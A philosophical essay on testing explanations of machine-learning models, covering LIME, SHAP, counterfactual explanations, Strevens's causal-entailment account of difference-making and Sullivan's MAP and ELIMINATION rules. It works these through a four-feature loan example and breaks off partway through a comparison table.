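# Causal Entailment as a Test for Explanations of Machine-Learning Models

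## Black-box models, their explanations, and the idea of a difference-maker

Explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out why a trained model gave the output it did. Philosophers of science have worked for much longer on the similar question of which factors present at an event explain it. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, a factor makes a difference to an event, and so belongs in its explanation, if the event no longer follows when that factor is removed from a causal derivation of it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposed judging xAI methods by rules based on that test. Whether the proposal works depends on what the methods produce and on what it means for part of an input to make a difference to an output.

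Many of the models at issue are classifiers, which are functions that take a list of features and return a label. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income and debts, and the label "approve" or "refuse". If $b$ is the function and $x$ is one applicant's features, then $b(x)$ is the decision. A learning algorithm fits $b$ to past cases, instead of a programmer writing it line by line, and the result can contain millions of interacting numbers.

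A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs people can obtain but cannot explain by inspecting the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated, while COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is secret. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does, which is one reason she would rather replace black boxes than explain them.

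### Three ways of explaining an output

Most xAI methods explain $b$'s behavior without examining its internals. The fact to be explained, the explanandum, is usually that $b$ gave a certain output for a certain input. The methods account for this fact with something simpler, either a small model or just a list of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed treating any such account as a model in its own right, the explanation model, denoted here by $e$.

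LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates $b$ by a linear formula in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it and tried it on texts and images. The procedure makes thousands of damaged copies of the input, each with a random selection of its words deleted or its patches greyed out, and runs $b$ on every copy. It then fits a linear model $e$ to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, $e$ minimizes

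$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(b(z)-e(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $z'$ records which parts of the input survive in the copy $z$, $D$ measures the copy's distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps $e$ short, and those weights are what the user sees. In one trial the model sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either.

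SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the output among the features as if they were players sharing a prize. Lundberg and Lee took the rule of division, the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. Let $F$ be the set of all $M$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the average output of $b$ over cases that match the input on the features in $S$. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

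The formula averages the change in $v$ when feature $i$ becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. Take a model that outputs 1 when two independent features are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, and suppose each is "yes" half the time. With neither feature known, the average output is 1/4. One known "yes" raises it to 1/2, and the second raises it to 1. Each feature adds 1/4 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes second, so each gets 3/8, and 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division, among additive ones, meets three conditions: the baseline and the credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. The averages $v(S)$ are hard to compute exactly, and one common shortcut fills in the unknown features as though they were independent of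 the known ones. When features are correlated, the shortcut can give different credits from the definition.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general form, $b$ returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and all the others had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is the smallest that produces the other score. But there is no agreed measure of how small a change is, and several different changes may reverse the same decision, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving people a varied set will often help.

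### Rudin's objection

One of Rudin's arguments against explaining black boxes is that the explanations "must be wrong". If $e$ matched $b$ on every input, people could use $e$, which they can follow, and nobody would need $b$. So if there is a reason to keep $b$, $e$ must differ from it on at least one input. An $e$ that agrees with $b$ 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person given a single explanation does not know whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

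Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, had already conceded the premise. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and they asked only for faithfulness near the input in question. This reply is partly fair. An $e$ that is wrong for some inputs may still be right near that one, and a counterfactual explanation, which reports what $b$ does with two particular inputs, need not be wrong at all. How much a 10% error rate damages trust depends on whether anyone knows where the errors fall.

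Rudin's second objection is that an $e$ can reproduce $b$'s outputs using the wrong features. I think this is the more serious objection for any method that relies on agreement rates.

A model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history without using race as a variable. A rule that cites race could still mimic its predictions fairly well, because both variables correlate with race in the American data. Rudin believes that something like this happened when the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

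### Idealization

Science is full of useful falsehoods, and Sullivan's reply to Rudin starts there. An idealization is a deliberate distortion in a model or theory. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas on the assumption that its particles never interact. Real particles do. Statistical mechanics can put the interactions back as a series of corrections:

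$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+B(T)\,\frac{n}{V}+C(T)\Bigl(\frac{n}{V}\Bigr)^2+\dots$$

The coefficients $B$ and $C$ depend on the forces between particles. In a thin, hot gas the corrections are close to zero and the more accurate calculation gives nearly the same result as the simple law, which confirms that the interactions hardly matter there. At high pressure they do matter, and the law fails. The gas law is therefore also wrong under some conditions, but physicists know which ones and use other equations there, such as van der Waals's.

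Sullivan contrasts this with a model from RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The 5 km limit was later replaced. According to the Dutch law firm VBK, a calculation distance of 25 km has applied to all nitrogen-emitting projects since January 2022. Nitrogen travels farther than 25 km, so the new rule still distorts the results, but it no longer skews the comparison between roads and farms in the old way.

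On Sullivan's account, the two cases differ in what they distort. A difference-maker is a factor that affects whether the explanandum holds. Minimalist idealization, a notion Sullivan takes from Strevens, distorts only factors that make no difference, so that the difference-makers stand out. The gas law meets this standard for thin, hot gases, but the 5 km limit did not, because the distance road nitrogen travels affects how much of the pollution comes from roads.

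The philosopher Will Fleisher defended xAI along these lines in 2022. As Sullivan reports his argument, methods such as LIME count as minimalist idealizations because they simplify, flag the difference-makers, and focus on a specific causal pattern in the black box. A person can work through a short linear formula by hand. A weight of zero marks a feature as unimportant, much as the gas law marks interactions as unimportant by leaving them out. By keeping to one neighbourhood, LIME picks out, from the countless regularities in $b$, one that bears on the case at hand. If the analogy holds, an explanation can help someone understand $b$ even if it disagrees with $b$ in places and computes its answers quite differently.

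Sullivan objects that this describes what the methods aim to do and leaves open whether they succeed. Physicists can check the gas law against the series of corrections, but a zero weight in LIME comes from a fitting procedure, and the feature given that weight may still matter a good deal. Focusing on one pattern also fits the minimalist standard badly if it omits features that matter in order to highlight others. The appeal to idealization does not save the explanation that cites race either. That explanation misstates the features that produced the prediction, so a minimalist has to reject it as firmly as Rudin does. Both sides therefore need a way to tell difference-makers from other features. Sullivan does not settle on one, but she notes that difference-making might be causal, logical, probabilistic or mathematical, and that the choice affects which rules an explanation has to satisfy.

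Explanations also differ in whether they are about the model or the world. Sullivan's model-model question is how an explanation represents the black-box model; her model-world question is how a model or explanation represents the things the data are about. "The model refuses applicants with high debt" answers the first, and "people with high debt default more often" answers the second. The applicant on £30,000 may need both answers. The statement that £45,000 would have secured the loan can be exactly right about $b$ and can still fail as advice, because someone who changes jobs to earn more may also change other features that $b$ uses, such as years with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues say that their counterfactuals require no knowledge of the causal structure of the world. That is true when the statement is used as a report on $b$, but Sullivan argues that using it as advice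 requires such knowledge.

### The loan example

A model small enough to check by hand makes it easier to compare tests. A lender's classifier $b$ has four yes/no features: adequate income, low debt, a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot), and a home postcode in a listed area. Its rule is:

**approve if and only if income is adequate AND (debt is low OR there is a guarantor).**

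Postcode is an input, but the rule does not use it. The applicant has "yes" on all four features, and $b$ approves the loan. In the data, income, debt and guarantor are independent of one another, and each is "yes" half the time. Postcode agrees with income 90% of the time and is otherwise independent of the rest. This $b$ is hardly a black box, since its rule is known, but it is useful because anyone can compare an explanation of it with the rule.

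Rudin's second charge is easy to reproduce here. Let $e$ be the same rule with postcode in place of income. The two rules disagree only when postcode and income differ (one applicant in ten) and the applicant also has low debt or a guarantor (three in four), which is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5% of applicants. So $e$ agrees with $b$ for 92.5% of applicants, including this one, even though it relies on postcode, which $b$ never uses.

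Even with postcode set aside, we need a test to decide which features made the difference to this approval. If income were inadequate, $b$ would refuse the loan. If debt were high, $b$ would still approve it because of the guarantor, and if there were no guarantor, $b$ would still approve it because of the low debt. But if debt were high and there were no guarantor, $b$ would refuse it. One person might conclude that neither debt nor guarantor mattered, and another that both did.

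## Causal entailment in Strevens's theory of explanation

Low debt and the guarantor pose a problem familiar from the philosophy of causation. Given adequate income, either would have secured the loan without the other. So neither passes the simplest test for a cause, the counterfactual test, on which $c$ caused the event $E$ if $E$ would not have happened without $c$. The test also fails when something else would have produced $E$ without $c$. In *Mackie Remixed* (2007), Strevens instead asks whether $E$ still follows from the premises once we delete $c$ from them, an idea he adapts from the philosopher John Mackie. He had already presented the theory as an account of explanation in *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified – Causally* (2004). In the book *Depth* (2008) he develops it at length and calls it the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point.

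### Mackie's condition

Mackie held in 1974 that a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for its effect. For Strevens the important parts of this formula are that the whole condition is sufficient and the cause is a non-redundant part of it. Everything in the condition must also be true. His example is a prince who throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. The premises are roughly these:

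1. The prince threw the ball at time $t$, from a certain point and with a certain velocity.
2. Nothing interfered with its flight.
3. The jar was in a certain position at time $t+1$.
4. By the laws of physics, such a throw breaks a jar in that position if nothing interferes.

Together the premises entail that the jar broke. Without premise 1, the others do not entail this, so the throw was a cause. In general, let $\Gamma$ be a set of true premises that entails $E$. A premise $c$ in $\Gamma$ is non-redundant if the remaining premises do not entail $E$, written $\Gamma\setminus\{c\}\not\models E$. A factor is a cause of $E$ if it is a non-redundant part of at least one such $\Gamma$.

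Removing a premise is different from denying it. A fuller list of premises would include the strength of gravity. Removing that premise leaves the strength of gravity open, rather than implying that there is no gravity. Gravity could then be so strong that the ball drops to the ground well short of the jar. The other premises therefore no longer entail that the jar breaks, so gravity counts as a cause.

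Since $\Gamma$ as a whole entails $E$, removing $c$ breaks the derivation exactly when there is a possible situation in which the other premises are true and both $c$ and $E$ are false. This situation can be remote, whereas the counterfactual test considers only situations close to the actual one, so the two tests can disagree. Suppose the premises give the ball's weight as exactly 2 kg. A slightly lighter ball would still have broken the jar, which suggests that the exact weight did not matter. But if we delete the weight, the remaining premises allow the ball to weigh 2 grams, and the derivation fails. The exact weight was therefore a cause of the breaking on Mackie's original condition. Strevens avoids this awkward result by allowing us to loosen a premise as well as delete it.

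What counts as a cause also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Strevens wants to explain why the jar broke, and it would have broken even if the shards had flown a little differently. If we asked for the causes of the exact pattern of shards, almost everything nearby would qualify. A heavy bystander's gravity shifts the shards very slightly, so a derivation of their exact paths would need a premise about the bystander.

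### From sufficiency to causal entailment

Logical sufficiency is not enough for causation, because a reliable correlation can supply it. Strevens adapts an example of Mackie's to the two banks of the Bosphorus. On each bank, soldiers assemble when they hear their horn. The sultan has both horns sounded at the same time, but neither can be heard across the water. The generalization that the Asian soldiers assemble whenever the European horn sounds is therefore true and reliable. Together with the fact that the European horn sounded, it entails that the Asian soldiers assembled. Without that fact, the entailment fails. The European horn therefore meets Mackie's condition for causing the Asian soldiers to assemble, even though they could not hear it. Similarly, postcode can stand in for income in a rule that mimics the lender's.

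Strevens responds by requiring every premise to characterize a causal influence on the event $E$. A premise may describe an event that influenced $E$, a causal law through which it did so, or a background condition that must hold for the law to operate. Sound from the European horn never reaches the Asian soldiers, so this requirement excludes the horn from the explanation.

A second kind of false cause shows that restricting the premises is still not enough. Suppose the grand vizier killed the sultan by poisoning his wine, and a courtier had sneezed earlier. In a derivation of the death, we can replace the premise about the poisoning with two others: "the courtier sneezed" and "either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". Both are true, and together they entail the poisoning, so the death still follows. The premise about the sneeze is now essential to the derivation.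 The sneeze may even have had a negligible physical influence on the death, as any bystander's gravity does.

Strevens solves this by also restricting the steps of the derivation. Each step must correspond to a link in the causal process that produced the event. The step from the poisoning to the death meets this requirement, but the step from the sneeze and the "either/or" premise to the poisoning does not, because no physical process leads from the courtier's sneeze to the vizier's act. A derivation is a causal entailment if every step meets the requirement.

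*Depth* contains a more formal definition, which Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, quotes. A causal law has roughly the form "if $P(c)$ and $Z$, then $Q(E)$", where $P$ is a property of the cause, $Q$ is a property of the effect and $Z$ stands for background conditions. The basic step is then

$$P(c),\quad Z,\quad \bigl(P(c)\wedge Z\bigr)\rightarrow Q(E)\quad\therefore\quad Q(E).$$

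Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A derivation between fully detailed physical events is a causal entailment if it applies modus ponens to a causal law, or links several such steps. For a loosely described event such as "the jar broke", every detailed way of making the premises true must causally entail some detailed way of making the conclusion true.

### Removing and loosening premises

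To find difference-makers, we start with a causal entailment of the event, which usually includes far more detail than necessary. We remove each premise that the entailment doesn't need, then replace the remaining premises with weaker ones, as long as the event still follows.

The cannonball example shows why weakening matters. We cannot delete the ball's weight, but we can replace "exactly 2 kg" with "between 1 and 10 kg", and the jar still breaks throughout that range. (Strevens includes an upper limit because a ball that is too heavy cannot be thrown.) So it made a difference that the ball was fairly heavy, but its exact weight did not matter.

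This procedure favours general explanations. In *Depth*, Strevens says that it is fine to explain sodium's reactivity by its loosely bound outer electrons, but better to add that sodium is an alkali metal and that all alkali metals have such electrons. Potochnik quotes this passage in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* and gives the example of a cup of coffee that has reached room temperature after several hours in an office. The explanation can leave out the coffee's starting temperature almost entirely, because hot coffee and cold tea would both have ended up at 70 degrees Fahrenheit there.

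### Backup throwers and two scimitars

The theory's main advantage over the counterfactual test is its treatment of preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. Suppose the prince's grandmother would certainly have broken the jar if he had failed. The jar would then have broken without his throw, so the counterfactual test doesn't count the throw as a cause. Mackie accepted this kind of verdict in a similar case, denying that two criminals had caused a result that their boss would otherwise have sent others to bring about. Strevens thinks Mackie's own condition gives a better answer. The four premises about the prince's throw entail the breaking, and none of them is about his grandmother. If we add a premise about her readiness to throw, the prince's throw becomes redundant in the larger set. But a cause needs to be non-redundant in only one set of true premises, and the throw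 is non-redundant in the original set.

Strevens's criterion does not count the grandmother's throw as a cause if she throws just after the prince, with perfect aim, and his ball breaks the jar first. A separate derivation from her throw would need the premise that the jar was in position when her ball got there. That premise is false because the jar was already in pieces.

Strevens also considers a case in which the backup helps the actual cause. The prince throws badly and his grandmother throws well, but the balls collide in mid-air, which deflects his into the jar and hers away from it. His throw is a cause even though any derivation that uses it must also mention hers, and hers would have broken the jar without his. To derive the breaking from her throw alone, we would need the premise that nothing interfered with her ball, but his ball did. The other premises therefore do not entail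 the breaking without his throw.

In one case, Strevens cannot exclude the wrong explanation by pointing to a false premise. The grandmother resolves to smash the jar in ten minutes if it is still intact, and the prince breaks it before then. Together with her reliability, her resolution entails that the jar will break whether or not the prince breaks it. Strevens excludes this explanation by adding to the definition a requirement that the premises identify something that helps to cause the event in every situation in which they are true. Her resolution would have caused the breaking if the prince had stayed away, but because he came, it did not. The requirement correctly excludes her resolution, but Strevens adds it for this purpose and does not derive it from the rest of the theory.

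In symmetric overdetermination, unlike preemption, neither cause produces the effect before the other does. For example, two guards throw scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, and both blades pierce his heart. Neither throw is a cause under the counterfactual test, but both are under Mackie's condition, since we can derive the death from either throw without mentioning the other.

Strevens reaches a different conclusion after loosening the premises. The exact path of a blade does not matter as long as it hits the heart, so the final explanation is that a scimitar struck the intruder's heart and did massive damage. This description fits both throws. The explanation needs only one of them, so they are not a joint cause. They are not two separate causes either, because loosening leaves a single explanation and nothing in it determines which throw it describes. Strevens thinks this matches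 our hesitation about such cases. It does explain the hesitation, but it gives no yes-or-no answer about whether a particular guard's throw was a cause.

Other philosophers also use removal to handle overdetermination. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) remove information about which events occurred until it is no longer settled whether the effect occurs. An event counts as a cause only if the effect then follows from that event. But Ackermans (2025) argues that Andreas and Günther's related theory of "factual difference-making" is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one, and that a fully counterfactual theory gives the same verdicts in the scenarios they discuss. This argument does not directly concern Strevens, whose theory also requires causal entailment, but it suggests that handling these cases well is not enough to show that removal is better than every counterfactual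 test.

### Cohesion and frameworks

Weakening a premise can go too far. If a rock broke a window, we could replace "a rock hit the window" with "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window". The new premise is more general and still entails that the window breaks. But the possibility of a sonic boom adds nothing to our understanding of what the rock did.

Strevens rules out such disjunctions by requiring cohesion, which means that all the detailed ways the premises could be true must involve similar causal processes, with no gaps between one process and the next. The range from 1 to 10 kg meets this requirement because the weights and the impacts both vary continuously, whereas rocks and sonic booms fail it because no continuous range of processes connects them. *Depth* offers a partial test in terms of fundamental physics. Each process traces a path through the space of possible physical states,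 and the paths must form a single connected group.

The whole process matters here, not just its beginning. Hall imagines two projectile launches that start almost identically but break a window in very different ways. In one, the projectile hits the window. In the other, it misses but breaks the sound barrier, and the boom shatters the glass.

Cohesion would rule out many ordinary scientific explanations if Strevens did not also allow frameworks. A framework is a set of facts that we presuppose in an explanation and do not test for difference-making. In *Explanation and Understanding*, Potochnik gives the example of someone who swallowed poison, took an antidote and survived. The poisoning did not help him survive, but if we hold it fixed, we can say that the antidote made the difference. Similarly, we usually take the presence of oxygen for granted when we explain a fire.

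A framework can also include a mechanism whose workings we leave unspecified. We can then explain what happens given that some part of a system does its job, however it physically does so. Cohesion does not apply to the presupposed part, because we are not trying to explain it. Strevens accepts such explanations but ranks them below "deep standalone" ones, which presuppose no mechanism and trace high-level laws back to physics.

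### Why some distortions do no harm

The defence of idealization that Fleisher and Sullivan draw on follows from the procedure of loosening. Suppose a model of the broken jar gives the cannonball's weight as 5 kg. This is false, but the explanation needs only a weight between 1 and 10 kg, and both 5 kg and the true weight fall in that range. A weight of 2 grams would not be acceptable, because it falls outside the range. Someone who knows that the 5 kg figure is a deliberate distortion can also learn from it that the exact weight did not matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Strevens regards idealizations in general this way.

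The ideal gas law is harmless in the same way for a thin, hot gas if we want to explain only its approximate pressure. If we want to explain the pressure to many decimal places, the interactions between particles make a difference. Whether an idealization is harmless therefore depends on what we want to explain.

Whether a distortion is safe also depends on what else the model distorts. A model of the intruder's death can omit either scimitar, but if it omits both, nothing is left to explain the death. Checking each distortion separately therefore doesn't show that they are safe together.

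*Depth* also relaxes the rule that idealizations must leave difference-makers alone, allowing an explanation to give up a little accuracy for a large gain in generality. Strevens's example is the exact orbit of Mars. The other planets affect it, so they are difference-makers, but an explanation may leave them out because their effect is small. Potochnik quotes his claim that difference-makers dropped in this way "literally make no contribution to our understanding". She objects that this breaks the link between making a difference and being relevant to an explanation. An astronomer who already knows about the sun's pull may want to know precisely what the other planets add. Her objection is convincing, because an effect that can reasonably be left out for one purpose may still be relevant for another.

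### Objections to the theory

The most detailed objection is to the idea that a causal entailment "mirrors" the process that produced the event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens leaves this idea largely intuitive. Deriving an effect from its cause mirrors the process, while deriving the cause from the effect does not. Hall argues that even the formal definition fails to separate causes from backups.

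His example is a small network of neurons. A main neuron fires and stimulates a relay, which makes the target fire. A backup neuron fires at the same moment and would have made the target fire through its own relay, but the main neuron blocks that relay. Intuitively, the target fired because of the main neuron. Four premises entail that the target fired, whether or not the main neuron did: the backup neuron fired, the network has these connections, nothing outside interfered, and the neurons obey their usual laws. Without the first premise, the other three do not entail this.

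Strevens might say that this entailment is not causal because the backup had no influence on the target. To block this reply, Hall stipulates that the backup gives off radiation that changes the colour in which the target fires. The backup now influences how the target fires, though not whether it does. At the level of physical detail, a law connects the state of the backup and its surroundings to the state of the target two moments later. Applying modus ponens to that law appears to satisfy the definition in *Depth*.

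Strevens responded to his critics in *Replies to Weatherson, Hall, and Lange* (2012). The extra clause in *Mackie Remixed*, which excluded the grandmother's resolution, does not clearly help, because the backup neuron influences the target's firing in some way whichever route the signal takes. Cohesion is more promising, because the four premises could be true with either route, and if the two routes differ enough, they do not form a cohesive set. The explanation that cites the backup would then fail even if its entailment is causal.

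But this reply relies heavily on a vague requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which two people throw rocks at a bottle, one just after the other, and only the first rock breaks it. To avoid counting the later throw as a cause, Strevens seems to need the two processes to be non-contiguous, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. Yet he treats wings of different materials and flexibility as similar enough to share an explanation of lift. Either judgment might be right, but it is hard to see what principle yields both.

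The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this complaint more general. The reviewers object that the final explanation is supposed to strike the best balance of generality, cohesion and accuracy, but Strevens gives no adequate way to measure them or trade them off. They also suggest that his theory might recommend its own replacement by a more general and only slightly less accurate theory of explanation. This second objection is weak, because Strevens's standards apply to causal models of events and regularities, and a philosophical theory of explanation is not such a model.

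Hall would keep cohesion but base it on whatever grouping of causal processes best organizes our causal knowledge. He compares this to arranging a sequence of numbers beginning 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5, which looks confusing until we write it in rows of four and see that the columns are familiar sequences, such as the odd numbers and the powers of two. Similarly, a good classification might group the main neuron's route with many ordinary cases of one neuron firing another. Fundamental physics would then not have to settle every question of similarity, but Hall admits that no one has yet built a proper theory of how to organize causal information.

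Potochnik's objection is that scientists do not seem to share Strevens's preference for cohesive explanations. Her main example is the Lotka–Volterra equations for populations of prey, $x$, and predators, $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y.$$

The prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and the predators die off at rate $\gamma$, while $\beta$ and $\delta$ give the effects of their encounters on the two populations. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies can both fit this description, although the physical processes have little in common. Strevens can accept the equations within a framework that takes for granted that one species preys on the other. But he still has to say that an explanation is better if it spells out how the predation works.

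Potochnik sees no sign that biologists agree, since they use properties such as fitness, heritability and camouflage without trying to replace them with physical descriptions. Many of Strevens's own examples rely on frameworks too. She proposes treating explanations with frameworks as full explanations, and choosing what goes into the framework according to the interests of the people asking. On this view, two people could correctly name different difference-makers for the same event because they hold different facts fixed.

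Strevens describes his project as an account of the explanations scientists actually give, so replying that biologists ought to prefer deeper ones would change its aim. A better defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly endorses, is that when very different systems behave in the same way, an explanation that leaves the similarity as a coincidence seems incomplete. But the similarity may not come from similar physical processes. Physicists explain why magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points by showing that most of their physical details are irrelevant. This resembles Strevens's removal of non-difference-makers, yet the systems that share the explanation are physically very different. Some philosophers go further and say that such explanations are not causal at all, which Strevens denies.

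Another possible objection is that Strevens takes causal influence from fundamental physics, which some philosophers think contains no causation, or at least none with a direction. If the laws are deterministic both forwards and backwards in time, the complete state of the world after the jar breaks entails that the prince threw the ball, just as the earlier state entails that the jar would break. The laws alone then don't determine which derivation follows the causal process.

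Strevens accepts that his theory requires a lot of physical laws and thinks they can provide it, but he does not argue for this in *Mackie Remixed*. He assumes that there are basic causal connections and leaves open which account of them is correct. If physics turns out not to supply them, one alternative is to start from the causal relations that biology and other higher-level sciences describe. Potochnik raises a similar possibility and expects Strevens to reject it, since he regards all high-level causal claims as claims about explanation. Removing and loosening premises would work the same way from that starting point, but cohesion would need a new definition, because Strevens defines it by the similarity of processes in fundamental physics.

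## Three entailment rules for explanations of a model

Strevens's test works on derivations, but LIME and SHAP produce weights and credits. To apply the test to these outputs, we need to define what it means to remove a premise from an explanation of $b$. Sullivan proposes a definition as part of a broader framework called SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations").

A researcher using SIDEs starts with the purpose of an explanation, then considers the idealization practice, which is the kind of distortion involved and the case for thinking it legitimate. Each practice rests on ideals, such as simplicity, and rules make those ideals measurable. The last stage is the explanation as users see it. An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. It can fail without anyone intending to mislead. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations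 Deceive*, similarly distinguishes unintentional deception, which can come from a method's limits, from deliberate deception.

The purpose comes first because it affects which distortions are acceptable. Suppose a lender's model refused someone mainly because of her age. Paying off a debt might get her the loan next time, but telling her to do so would hide the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan accepts such advice if the lender presents it as advice. She criticizes researchers who judge methods for giving advice by how well users understand the model, when they should ask whether users can act on the advice.

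### From an ideal to a rule

Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that LIME and SHAP practise minimalist idealization, whose ideals are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. But "isolate the difference-makers" doesn't specify what to run on $b$, or which result would count against an explanation. A rule has to specify both. *Put it to the Test* (2025) similarly argues that the outputs of xAI in science should be testable if they are to contribute to scientific understanding.

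Sullivan offers three candidate rules, MAP, ELIMINATION and PROB, to illustrate how to turn an ideal into a test. Gaps in the formulas therefore do not refute the framework, but they matter to anyone who wants to run the tests.

### MAP: the same output for every input

MAP requires the explanation model to agree with the black box everywhere:

$$\forall x\quad b(x)=e(x).$$

In the loan example, the lender's own rule passes, but the rule that uses postcode instead of income fails because it gives the wrong output for 7.5% of applicants.

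Sullivan notes that MAP's main weakness is that it ignores which features an explanation presents as relevant. Someone could give the applicant the correct rule with "postcode" highlighted as the main reason, and the explanation would still pass. The formula for $e$ can even mention postcode without changing the rule, if it has one clause for listed postcodes and another for unlisted ones, with the same conditions on income, debt and guarantor in each.

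If "for all $x$" covers only real applicants, more wrong explanations pass. Suppose postcode and income agreed for every applicant instead of for 90% of them. The postcode rule would match $b$ on every real case, and only an invented applicant with an adequate income and an unlisted postcode would show that they differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem. It treats an explanation as a simpler substitute that answers a chosen set of questions about a system, and shows that incompatible substitutes can do equally well if the questions don't distinguish them.

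One remedy is to let $x$ range over every combination of features, including combinations that never occur. By contrast, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) includes the principle that feature-importance explanations should be evaluated on inputs that resemble the real data, and it notes that LIME and SHAP often rely on inputs that do not. But the invented applicant is useful for finding out which features $b$ uses, because the model's output for that applicant is the only evidence here that separates income from postcode.

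MAP also does not require $e$ to be simple, since an exact copy of $b$ passes. If a simple $e$ passes, Rudin's argument that people could use $e$ and discard $b$ applies again. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) holds that any explanation that simplifies the underlying model must err on some inputs. This is true if simplifying means computing a different function. But a network with millions of weights might compute exactly the lender's rule, and the written rule would then simplify the network without error.

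### ELIMINATION: removing what the explanation leaves out

ELIMINATION is closer to Strevens's procedure and applies to one decision at a time. Let $X$ be the set of the applicant's features, and let $I_e$ be the features that $e$ treats as irrelevant. The rule is

$$\forall Y\subset I_e\quad b(X-Y)=b(X).$$

The equation means that removing the supposedly irrelevant features does not change the decision. A classifier normally needs a value for every feature, so we must choose one of several ways to interpret $b(X-Y)$. Here, the equation holds if $b$ gives the same output whatever values the removed features take.

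An explanation that cites adequate income and low debt treats guarantor and postcode as irrelevant. It passes because those two facts guarantee approval whatever the other two features are. An explanation that cites adequate income and the guarantor passes for the same reason. Citing income alone isn't enough, because $b$ would reject an applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor.

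But the rule checks only the features that an explanation leaves out. If it leaves out nothing, $I_e$ is empty and the equation reduces to $b(X)=b(X)$. A list of all four features, including postcode, therefore passes. For a model with a thousand features, a list of all thousand would pass too.

A related problem affects a different test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026). In this test, a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained system would do in altered situations. An explanation that states only a few simple behaviours can make prediction easier, so the paper recommends reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is.

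ELIMINATION can get the same protection from a second clause, which says that every feature the explanation keeps must be needed:

$$\forall f\in X\setminus I_e\quad b\bigl(X-(I_e\cup\{f\})\bigr)\neq b(X).$$

Here "$\neq$" means that the remaining features no longer guarantee the output. The test must remove $I_e$ first and then each kept feature in turn. Otherwise low debt and the guarantor would each seem unnecessary, because the other would still be in place. Only income would seem necessary, and income alone fails the first clause, so no explanation could pass.

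When both clauses are in their correct form, exactly two explanations of this approval pass: income with low debt, and income with the guarantor. Each is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that the actual values of its features guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and that no smaller subset does so.

The symbol $\subset$ is also ambiguous. Some mathematicians use it for any subset, including the whole set, and others only for proper subsets, which leave out at least one member. Sullivan's gloss that "we can remove those features" suggests that she means to include the whole set. If $Y$ can only be a proper subset, some bad explanations pass. For example, an explanation that cites income and postcode treats debt and guarantor as irrelevant. We can remove either of these without affecting the approval, and the rule never requires us to remove both, so the explanation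 passes.

The explanation that cites income alone still fails on this reading. Postcode now belongs to $I_e$, so debt and guarantor together form a proper subset, and removing them breaks the guarantee. Adding an irrelevant feature to a failing explanation thus makes it pass. The postcode rule also passes, because it leaves out only income. The only proper subset of a one-member set is the empty set, so the test never covers the case without income.

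| Features cited for the approval | Any subset | Proper subsets only | Any subset, plus second clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | pass | pass | fail |
| Income, debt, guarantor | pass | pass | fail |
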